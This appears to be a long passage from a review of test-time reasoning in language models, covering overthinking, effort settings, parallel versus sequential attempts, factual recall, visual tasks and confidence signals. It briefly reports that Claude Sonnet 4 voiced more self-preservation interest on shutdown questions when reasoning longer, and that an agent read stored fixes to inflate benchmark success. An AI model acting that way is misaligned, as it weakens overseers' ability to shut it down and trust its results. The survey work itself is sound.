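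Random scatter is also unlikely to explain the gain on GSM8K, where the model was already right on 82.2% of the questions. If extra thinking replaced one answer in ten with a different random answer, accuracy would lose 8.2 points from right answers and gain at most 1.8 from wrong ones. Accuracy can rise only if the changes fall mainly on wrong answers. Useful checking could cause that, but so could random changes limited to questions the model had gotten wrong.

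The entropy figures probably measure more than disagreement about the answer. On MATH-500, 78.3% of answers were right when entropy reached 3.0. For disagreement alone to produce that entropy, the remaining fifth would have to be spread over more than a thousand different wrong answers per question, even if the unit is bits. Ghosal and colleagues compute entropy from the probability of the answer text, so differences in wording may account for much of the increase.

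*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a less random decline, in which forcing a model to keep reasoning raises accuracy at first but then makes the model unstable, with repetitive output and more errors.

### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" for two different things. A model may reach the right answer, keep thinking and end with the same answer, which wastes tokens, or it may reach the right answer and end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call the first kind verbose and the second harmful, and measure them separately.

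The researchers had a model write a full trace, then split it at line breaks. Before the first step and at every break, they appended a statement that the answer had suddenly become clear. This made the model give a probe answer, a short trial answer from unfinished thinking. A trace counts as harmful overthinking if any probe answer was right but the final answer was wrong. They also calculated the accuracy of a hindsight oracle, which stops each trace at the first right probe answer. This is an unattainable reference because it requires having the right answer in advance.

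Most of the tests used models that reason about images. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, five such models reached a right answer and then abandoned it on 3.9% to 7.8% of questions. In one case, a model correctly concluded that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase. The most common causes of such reversals were faulty logic and misread images, never arithmetic errors.

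The rates for text-only models are much higher:

| Model and test | No thinking | Full trace | Hindsight oracle | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The GPQA figures partly reflect lucky guesses. Each question has four options, and Qwen3's traces averaged about 125 steps, each followed by a probe answer. A model guessing at random would have a 76% chance of picking the right letter at least once in five independent tries. If it then finished on a wrong letter, the method would count this as a correct solution that the model had abandoned. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the harmful rate in their image tests was higher on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple choice (11%),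 the opposite of what guessing would produce. But the two groups contain different questions, and the free-form ones may be harder.

Lucky guesses are rare on AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, but the samples appear to be small. All of Qwen3's AIME percentages are multiples of 1/12 and all of InternS1's are multiples of 1/18, which suggests as few as 12 and 18 problems. Losing a right answer on 4 out of 12 problems is striking, but with so few problems the true rate could easily be half or double that.

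Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping the image models once several consecutive probe answers agreed. Requiring five matching answers shortened traces from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The reported rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which is hard to accept. Accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions on which the right answer ever appeared, and that sum rose from 76.6% to 82.7%, even though a shortened trace can't contain a right answer that the full trace lacks. The accuracy figures still suggest that stopping on agreement fails to capture the oracle's gain.

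Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements on a much larger scale in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They drew 16 traces per question from six models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and took 16 probe answers at each stopping point instead of one. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after a trace's accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.0 percentage points lower than at that peak. The loss was 1.8 points on MATH-500, 4.9 on AIME, 12.4 on LiveCodeBench and 17.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

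Using 16 probe answers at each stopping point reduces the problem of lucky guesses but doesn't remove it. If the model's answer is right half the time at each of 32 stopping points, the highest-scoring point will still score about 75% on average, so the trace will seem to lose 25 points even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. This inflation is largest when a model is unsure and close to zero when it is nearly always right, which may be one reason the loss is so large on GPQA-Diamond and so small on MATH-500.

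The evidence for wasted thinking is firmer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) locates the first step at which a model's trial answer matches its eventual final answer, right or wrong. Across five models, 41% to 52% of the tokens came after that step. Guan and colleagues likewise found that most later steps left accuracy unchanged. These tokens are easy to identify once the model has finished, but when it first reaches its final answer, that answer looks no different from one it will later correct.

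### Starting again from a right answer

Resampling avoids the bias of picking the best moment in hindsight. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) probed a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters for an answer every 512 tokens on MATH-500. They generated four new continuations from the first point at which each trace had a correct answer, regardless of how the trace ended, for a total of 379 starting points.

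Continuing the traces from points where the answer was right lowered accuracy from 100% to 96.4%. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and the losses came mostly from a few problems. In a separate set of fresh traces, ten problems out of 367 produced 40% of the reversals. Because the test started only from right answers, it measured losses but left out traces that were wrong at the same stage and later recovered.

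When Zhou, Rong and Lin counted both, choosing the best stopping point in hindsight gained only 1.8 points over full traces for this model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter version. This is close to the 1.8 points Guan and colleagues found on MATH-500. The number of reversals found also depends on how often the traces are checked. In 240 traces, Zhou, Rong and Lin found five reversals when they checked every 512 tokens and seven when they checked every 256.

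At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they also inserted a claim into the trace that the earlier work was mistaken and the answer should be a particular wrong number. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue thinking, compared with 94.4% without the inserted claim. So even a small model can use further thinking to recover from a bad suggestion, at least on problems it has just solved.

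*VERS* (2026) compares stopping and continuing without selecting for right answers. The researchers let a model think until four probe answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens, and then either stopped it or let it continue from the same text. Stopping gave lower accuracy because, on average, the later thinking corrected more wrong answers than it made right answers wrong.

### Which traces are still running

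Some published curves show accuracy falling with length even when the model was free to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin show how this can happen without any answer getting worse. For example, if three of four traces have the right answer and two of those three finish early, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%.

The table splits the change in accuracy on MATH-500 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens into two parts, both in percentage points. The first compares the same traces at the two lengths, and the second is the effect of other traces finishing.

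| Model | Accuracy among running traces | Change within the same traces | Effect of traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, the traces that continued became more accurate. The apparent decline arose because easy questions dropped out, leaving harder ones. When the researchers raised the smallest model's limit to 16,384 tokens, the change within traces was still positive (+7.9 points), but too uncertain to rule out a small loss.

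The same effect probably contributes to DeepSeek-R1's failures on long traces in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. On MATH-500, the model answered correctly in 93% of the traces in the third and fourth tenths by length, but in 44% of those in the longest tenth.

Zhou, Rong and Lin's result does not explain the decline that Ghosal and colleagues found, because forcing a model to think longer does not change which questions are counted. The smallest model's average on GSM8K fell from 87.3% to 70.3%, so it must have lost right answers. The two sets of results are consistent if thinking helps until about the point where a model would stop by itself, and does harm when software makes the model think many times longer.

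### Larger and newer models

Ghosal and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two 32-billion-parameter models, a DeepSeek-R1 model and s1-32B, to reason at lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a loss of about half a problem. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five of the 198 questions.

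Zhou, Ling and colleagues rely more on their count of changed answers, in which losses exceed corrections after 7,000 tokens. That count contains an error. They describe it as all changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting length increases and reach zero at 16,000. Instead, the reported losses grow from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000. Without that count, their data show a plateau and perhaps a slight decline, but no collapse like the small model's on GSM8K.

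Extra thinking can still help newer models when something has made them stop too soon. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), putting a lot of other text in the prompt made models reason more briefly about olympiad problems. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of those traces improved the accuracy of both models tested, and also removing the extra text improved it further.

Among natural traces from larger models, longer ones are sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared short and long traces on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. To limit the influence of difficulty, it used only questions that had both kinds. On the harder half of the questions, long traces were more accurate than short ones for gpt-oss-120b (53% against 48%) and Qwen3-32B (45% against 22%), but less accurate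 for DeepSeek-R1 (48% against 61%). On the easier half, short traces were more accurate for every model. Questions within each half still differ in difficulty, but these figures make it unlikely that longer traces are generally less accurate.

### One long trace or several parallel ones

Even if longer thinking does no harm, the same tokens might be better used on several independent traces. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by dividing the same total token budget among such traces and taking a majority vote. For the smallest model on GSM8K, a budget of 16,000 tokens allows about 41 traces of natural length. Voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal trace, to about 92%. Using the budget on one trace extended with "Wait" lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points.

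This is good evidence that a user with 16,000 tokens and an easy question should not spend them all on repeated "Wait"s. It is weaker evidence about longer thinking in general, because it compares voting with forced continuation at its worst length. With about 1,100 tokens, a fifteenth as many, "Wait" reached 87.3%, some 5 points below the vote. The comparison also leaves out long traces that a model has learned to write in training. Voting also requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays and most programs.

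Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with larger models. They compared three, six or nine independent attempts with the same number of successive attempts, where each could build on the earlier ones. Successive attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons across three benchmarks and five models, from gpt-oss-20b to Kimi-K2. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B reached 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

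Their set-up limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens. That is often too few for an AIME problem, and voting among unfinished solutions helps little. In sequence, each attempt can continue where the last one ran out of tokens, so six attempts amount to a single trace of up to 24,576 tokens. The results support this explanation. The largest gains are on AIME, while on GPQA-Diamond four of the five models gained less than 8 points in every comparison, and usually less than 4. Ghosal and colleagues gave each parallel trace enough tokens to finish and found that voting worked better. The two studies suggest letting a trace finish first and using any remaining tokens for more traces.

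A model that repeatedly revises its answer can also get stuck on wrong answers. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of revising in gpt-oss-120b and two smaller models: rewriting from a summary of the last attempt, criticizing the last attempt and then rewriting it, and combining several earlier answers. In 53.8% of runs, the model settled within four rounds on a set of answers that it was then unlikely to leave. Some of these sets contained only wrong answers, even though another run on the same question had found the right one. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping them would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

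Getting stuck is nearly the opposite of the widening spread that Ghosal and colleagues describe, and it resembles the word-for-word repetition Wu saw after a second "Wait". Switching to a second model may help, since it may not get stuck in the same place. When Rance and colleagues switched between models during a run, the share of problems with at least one right answer was 3.3 percentage points higher than with the same number of parallel attempts. For the method that combines earlier answers, switching raised the accuracy of the returned answer by at least 2.2 points.

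## Effort settings learned in training and the tasks on which they help

Most users of reasoning models choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, rather than inserting "Wait". Higher settings usually raise accuracy on mathematics, logic and programming, though each step up tends to add less than the one before. They help little with recalling facts or reading images, and longer thinking lowers accuracy on some tasks that researchers designed to produce this effect.

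### How a model learns an effort setting

Effort training builds on the kind of reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, in which, as Raschka explains, software checks the model's final answers to problems in mathematics and programming. To add effort settings, developers can write the setting into the prompt and make the reward depend on it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, read a line such as "Reasoning: high" in the system prompt. The leading laboratories publish few details of their own methods, but a simple version would charge the model for length:

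reward = c − λL

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the trace in thousands of tokens, and λ is the charge per thousand tokens. Suppose λ is 0.05 at low effort and 0.005 at high effort, and an extra check takes 2,000 tokens and raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85%. The check adds 0.05 to the expected reward. It costs 0.10 at low effort, so the model learns to skip it, and 0.01 at high effort, so the model learns to make it. (These figures are invented.)

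Training of this kind rewards a model for correct answers at each length. At high effort, it reinforces the behaviour that leads to correct answers in long traces, such as checking a step, trying another approach or stopping at the right time. Forced continuation, by contrast, begins after the model would have stopped, and ordinary training never rewards what a model does after software overrides its stop.

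*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on one of its own models, shows that a trained effort setting can have consistent effects. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on each of eight benchmarks. Average length rose from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and from 29,100 to 86,100 on a set of much harder contest problems. Accuracy also changed smoothly, whereas Wu saw it fluctuate from one "Wait" to the next. This fits the idea that practice during training matters, but a stricter test would compare a trained setting with forced continuation in the same model at equal lengths.

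### What higher effort adds in current models

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high, 55 at xhigh (extra high) and 57 at max. Nine of the 14 points gained between low and max come from the step from low to medium.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the index at low effort and 66 at max, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), while its total output grew from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens. The score rose by an average of a little over two points for each doubling of tokens. The last step, from xhigh to max, added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%.

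The newest models are expensive to run at their top settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's current leader a score of 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index, with an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. This score is not comparable with Fable 5.1's because the firm has changed the index since it tested that model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 at its top setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and five points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

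Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared low and top effort in all these newer models. Their 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. They ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get 16 out of 16 if it answered each of the four variants four times. This measure is demanding, because a model that was right 98% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get all 16 right only 72% of the time.

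The table gives the change from low to top effort. Each company counts tokens differently, so the token figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Single attempts right (%) | All 16 right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 94.9 → 97.8 | 74.3 → 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 15 → 274 | 93.1 → 97.3 | 68.7 → 86.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 91.0 → 93.4 | 65.5 → 73.7 |
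| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 90.9 → 95.6 | 63.1 → 80.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 → 1,838 | 88.7 → 94.1 | 56.7 → 76.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 96.9 → 96.8 | 86.8 → 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 92.9 → 92.5 | 70.2 → 68.9 |

Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen used 13 and 23 times as many tokens at the top setting as at the low one and gained nothing. This is probably because they already think for several hundred tokens at low effort, which is enough for questions this easy. Among the study's 12 highest-ranked models, the five that averaged fewer than 35 tokens at low effort gained 17 to 32 points on the 16-out-of-16 measure, while the three that averaged more than 250 gained at most 2. Smaller models gained even when they already used many tokens at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, averaged 752 tokens at low effort and gained 31 points at the top setting.

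The gain from more effort also depends on how much room a model has to improve. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Going from low to xhigh raised GPT-5.5's score from 95.0% to 95.6%, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano went from 77.0% at its lowest setting to 84.3% at its highest. On *PetriBench* (2026), where a model has to work out how a system changes from state to state, more effort consistently raised accuracy, again with diminishing returns.

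### Agents work differently at higher effort

Effort affects results less consistently for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading their output. DeepSeek's model produced more tokens at each higher setting in every coding test, but this increase was only weakly related to its accuracy. Vals.ai, another testing firm, ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at all five of its settings. The Decoder gives the scores as 76.7% at low, 82% at medium, 89.8% at high, 88.3% at xhigh and 88.4% at max. The scores rose substantially up to high effort, and the small drop after that could be chance.

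Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, examined results on individual tasks for eight models from mid-2026. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it failed eight tasks it had solved at high, and solved five it had failed. Sun and colleagues stress such losses, but they ran each agent task only once per setting. When they ran another coding benchmark four times, tasks flipped from solved to unsolved about as often as expected by chance. The losses therefore matter to a user who gets only one run, but they don't show that extra effort made the model less likely to solve those tasks.

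The evidence on cost is firmer. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Each call processes the whole history again, so runs with more calls cost more even if the model thinks no longer on each one. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with no reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

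On one software benchmark, some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from finding the correct fix instead of working it out. The fix was in the project's stored history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and moving up only if a check shows that the attempt failed. This matched or beat the top setting for every model and benchmark. But the comparison favors their method, which gets another attempt after a failure and assumes a reliable way to detect failures. Programmers often have tests that can detect them, but someone asking a science question usually has no such check.

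Time limits can cancel the benefit of more thinking. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave models 25 minutes to find faults in neural networks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at xhigh, and Gemini 4 Neon did worse at xhigh (25%) than at any lower setting. Most of these differences mean little, because the test had only nine problems and one model's two runs at the same setting differed by 10 points.

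### Gains beyond the lengths used in training

If long thinking helps because the model practised it in training, the gains might end at the greatest length it practised. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguishes gains within the range of training from gains beyond it. Tillman calls the ability to keep improving beyond that range "compute extrapolation".

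Compute extrapolation means that a model's results keep improving when it uses more computing power than it did in training. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 thinking tokens on a task in training. Its accuracy may improve up to 100,000 tokens, but it would improve further with a million tokens, or even a billion, only if the model had compute extrapolation. The term also covers other ways of using more computing power, such as running more agents at once.

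A single unusually long training task would distort this definition, so Tillman sets the boundary, N, at the point where 99% of all training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. In one of Tillman's examples, every training task uses 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations except one, which uses 10²¹. It uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary tasks, so it would still move the boundary unless the run included about a million others, enough to keep it below 1% of the total.

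Tillman proposes measuring a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. For example, if a model gets 60% right at N, the trend predicts 70% at four times N, and the model reaches 66%, the slope is 6/10, or 0.6.

Tillman holds that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 improved with more compute only within the range used in training, and that laboratories began to master extrapolation beyond that range within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this because laboratories don't publish how much compute they used per task in training. Claude Fable 5.1's gains up to max effort, for instance, may lie entirely within its training range. One of the few models with a known limit, the Qwen3.5-4B model in *Budget Internalization*, did not become more accurate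 when "Wait" pushed it past its training budget. This fits Tillman's account of models without compute extrapolation, but the method of forcing the model to continue may also explain the result.

If a model keeps improving with far more compute than safety testers can afford, their results will understate what someone with a larger budget could do with it.

### Recalling facts

More thinking helps when a model can work out the answer from information it has. It doesn't help with a fact such as someone's year of birth if the model didn't learn it in training, because the model has nothing to derive it from.

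Zhao, Hooi and Ng (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, 2025) tested 14 models from 2025, without internet access, on three sets of factual questions. They varied thinking length with effort settings for the OpenAI and Grok models, token budgets for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and forced continuation for the small DeepSeek and Qwen models. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions when given this instruction, so the researchers left it out for those two.

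Higher effort settings barely changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, but did not improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smallest budgets had often cut its reasoning short.

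Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking. The table shows the increase on SimpleQA, as a share of all questions, when the models thought roughly eight to eleven times as long.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | over 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25 |

For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one trace, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, became more confident and wrongly answered 2005. By contrast, Grok-3 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points with more thinking. But in 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly. In both models, more thinking mostly changed how often they guessed.

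Zhao and colleagues also argue from theory that thinking can't add information about an arbitrary fact missing from both the prompt and the model's fixed weights, because thinking is computation on those two. This is correct, but it only sets an upper limit on what a model could achieve. If a model's weights contain 60% of the answers and a short trace retrieves 45%, longer thinking could still recover some of the rest. In the experiments, most of the models recovered few of these remaining answers.

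These figures are for models from 2025. Whether newer models guess more at high effort will depend partly on how their training rewards a wrong answer compared with "I don't know".

### Tasks built to make longer thinking fail

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as models think longer. They found no such effect on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, so they built their own tasks. Ghosal and colleagues did find that accuracy on GSM8K fell when they forced small models to write 16,000 tokens. Gema and colleagues tested larger models and asked for longer thinking instead of forcing it, and either difference could explain why they saw no decline.

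Researchers tested nine models from 2025 in two ways. In the controlled tests, they requested a set amount of thinking, through effort settings for OpenAI's models and prompt instructions for the others. In the natural tests, they generated five answers per question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. Only the controlled tests measure the effect of asking for more thinking.

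In the simplest task, the model has to count two fruits, such as an apple and an orange. The prompt puts irrelevant information before the question, such as a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious and the orange a navel. The answer is always two. With little or no thinking, the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought longer, and to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. Its traces show the model considering the simple answer but then returning to the irrelevant details.

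DeepSeek-R1 had the largest decline, with accuracy falling from 70% in its shortest traces to 30% in its longest when the problem included five distracting sentences. But the drop appeared only in the natural tests, so it does not show that longer thinking caused the errors. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the mathematical distractions, and it improved with longer thinking in the controlled tests with code.

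Gema and colleagues worded simple counting questions to resemble famous paradoxes. A question might start like the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then ask only how many rooms there are. OpenAI's models tended to apply the paradox's familiar solution even though the question didn't need it.

In another task, models predict a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from facts about the student's life. A model might sensibly start by giving most weight to hours of study, then after more thinking shift toward a factor such as sleep or stress, which sounds relevant but predicts the grade less well. Giving the models a few solved examples largely corrected this, presumably because the examples showed which facts mattered.

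The researchers also used logic puzzles about five people in a row, each with a different name, favorite food, hobby and so on. In one puzzle, the task was to work out where the person who likes salmon stands from at least 119 clues, such as that the person who likes pizza is not the one who likes carnations. Gema and colleagues report that all the models had difficulty staying focused on such puzzles in longer reasoning traces.

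The last failure concerns behavior instead of accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned longer about questions on an AI system's survival, such as how it would regard being shut down. This is a change in what the model wrote, and it doesn't show that the model would act to prevent a shutdown.

Kelly and colleagues found that models from late 2026 still sometimes solve the familiar version of a changed puzzle or accept a false premise. These mistakes appeared in 8% of the wrong answers they examined, but Kelly and colleagues don't report whether thinking longer makes them more likely. On simple logic questions, higher effort raised the 16-out-of-16 score by an average of 30 points, though this category had only two groups of questions. The decline on long logic puzzles in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that thinking longer is bad for deduction in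 general.

### Reading images

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. The most common errors are misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. More effort does little to reduce them. The table shows the change, in percent, in the 16-out-of-16 score from low to top effort for mathematical and symbolic tasks and for visual tasks.

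| Model | Mathematical and symbolic tasks | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.8 → 87.0 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 → 97.5 | 81.8 → 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |

Across the 18 models, the average gain was 1.9 points for counting objects and 2.0 for following arrows and pointers, but 28.5 for obeying constraints in text and 26.0 for reordering or editing strings. The reason is probably similar to the one for factual recall. A thinking model can recheck a calculation and correct a slip, but if its internal representation of a picture merges two overlapping keys into one, writing more about the picture won't separate them.

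Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score on visual tasks fell by 14 points, which suggests that thinking may sometimes override a correct first impression. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were only 51 groups of visual questions and only one model's score fell that much.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the test overrepresents the models' weak spots. Gains on everyday images may differ. Still, this is the only one of the four kinds of task for which the evidence for small gains comes from the leading models of late 2026.

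### Ranking stocks

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, tested whether more reasoning leads to better investment decisions. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, they gave DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite information about 100 US stocks and asked each model to score the stocks' likely returns over the next five days. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-scoring stocks and bet against the ten lowest, held these positions for five days and paid trading costs. They tested each model with price and volume data, with news, and with news from which names and dates had been removed to make it harder for the model to recognize events from its training.

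The researchers mainly compared low reasoning effort with the least reasoning each model allowed. The extra reasoning brought no clear gain in any of the nine combinations of model and information. They also tested DeepSeek-Flash at high and maximum effort, and returns did not rise steadily with effort.

Daily stock returns are so noisy that this test could have detected only a very large benefit. Chen and Wang counted a gain of at least 0.25 basis points a day as worthwhile (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). In a smaller test with repeated runs, the margin of error was about 7 basis points a day over 68 days of returns. Scaled to 241 days, the margin is still almost 4 basis points a day, so the test could reliably distinguish a gain from zero only if the gain was about that large, or roughly 10 percentage points a year.

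That smaller test also produced the one sign of harm. When DeepSeek-Flash worked from news without names, low effort reduced returns by 9.0 basis points a day compared with no reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 16.2). If reasoning had no effect, nine independent comparisons would still have a 37% chance of producing at least one such interval that excludes zero. Chen and Wang recommend the least reasoning as the default because more reasoning certainly costs more but may not help. That is sensible advice for these models, but the results don't show that reasoning makes investment decisions worse.

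*Quant-Arena* (2026) ran a related test in which nine models, including the newer GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, designed trading strategies instead of scoring stocks. The highest effort setting gave the best score for three of the nine. That is close to chance: if effort made no difference and each model had four settings, the highest would be best for about two.

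## What confidence signals measure and how well they predict correct answers

An effort setting applies to a whole request, but one reasoning trace may reach a correct answer after 500 tokens while another is still making mistakes after 20,000. Software could treat the two differently if it could tell them apart without knowing the correct answer. Researchers have tried using the model's token probabilities, its ratings of its own answers, its internal states and the agreement among its attempts. Most of these signals are only slightly better than chance at identifying which attempts at the same question are correct.

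### Signals from token probabilities

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ p(j) × log p(j)

The sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and the logarithm is the natural one.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a related number called token confidence. It is the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens:

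C = −(log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(k)) / k

When k = 3, top-three token probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give C = (0.02 + 4.61 + 5.30) / 3 = 3.31, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give C = (0.92 + 1.20 + 1.61) / 3 = 1.24.

The sharper distribution scores higher because of its less likely tokens. When the model is nearly certain, the top token has a probability near 1 and adds almost nothing to the score, but the other tokens have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. As Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) point out in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, the score describes the shape of the distribution, not the token that the software picked. The position would still score 3.31 if the software picked the token with a 1% chance.

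Token confidence can also be high when the model is undecided. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4998 and 0.0001 give a score of 3.53, which is higher than in the 98% case, because the third token is so unlikely. By entropy, the model is more certain in the 98% case (about 0.12, compared with 0.69 here). The difference matters if the two leading tokens are competing answers. Liu and colleagues use the top 20 tokens, most of which are usually improbable, so the score depends largely on how close to zero their probabilities are.

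A trace has thousands of tokens, and Fu and colleagues summarize their confidence in several ways:

| Summary | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Whole-trace average, or self-certainty | Mean over all tokens |
| Window confidence | Mean over the latest 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, recalculated at each token |
| Bottom 10% | Mean of the lowest tenth of the window values |
| Lowest window | The smallest window value |
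| Tail confidence | Mean over the last 2,048 tokens |

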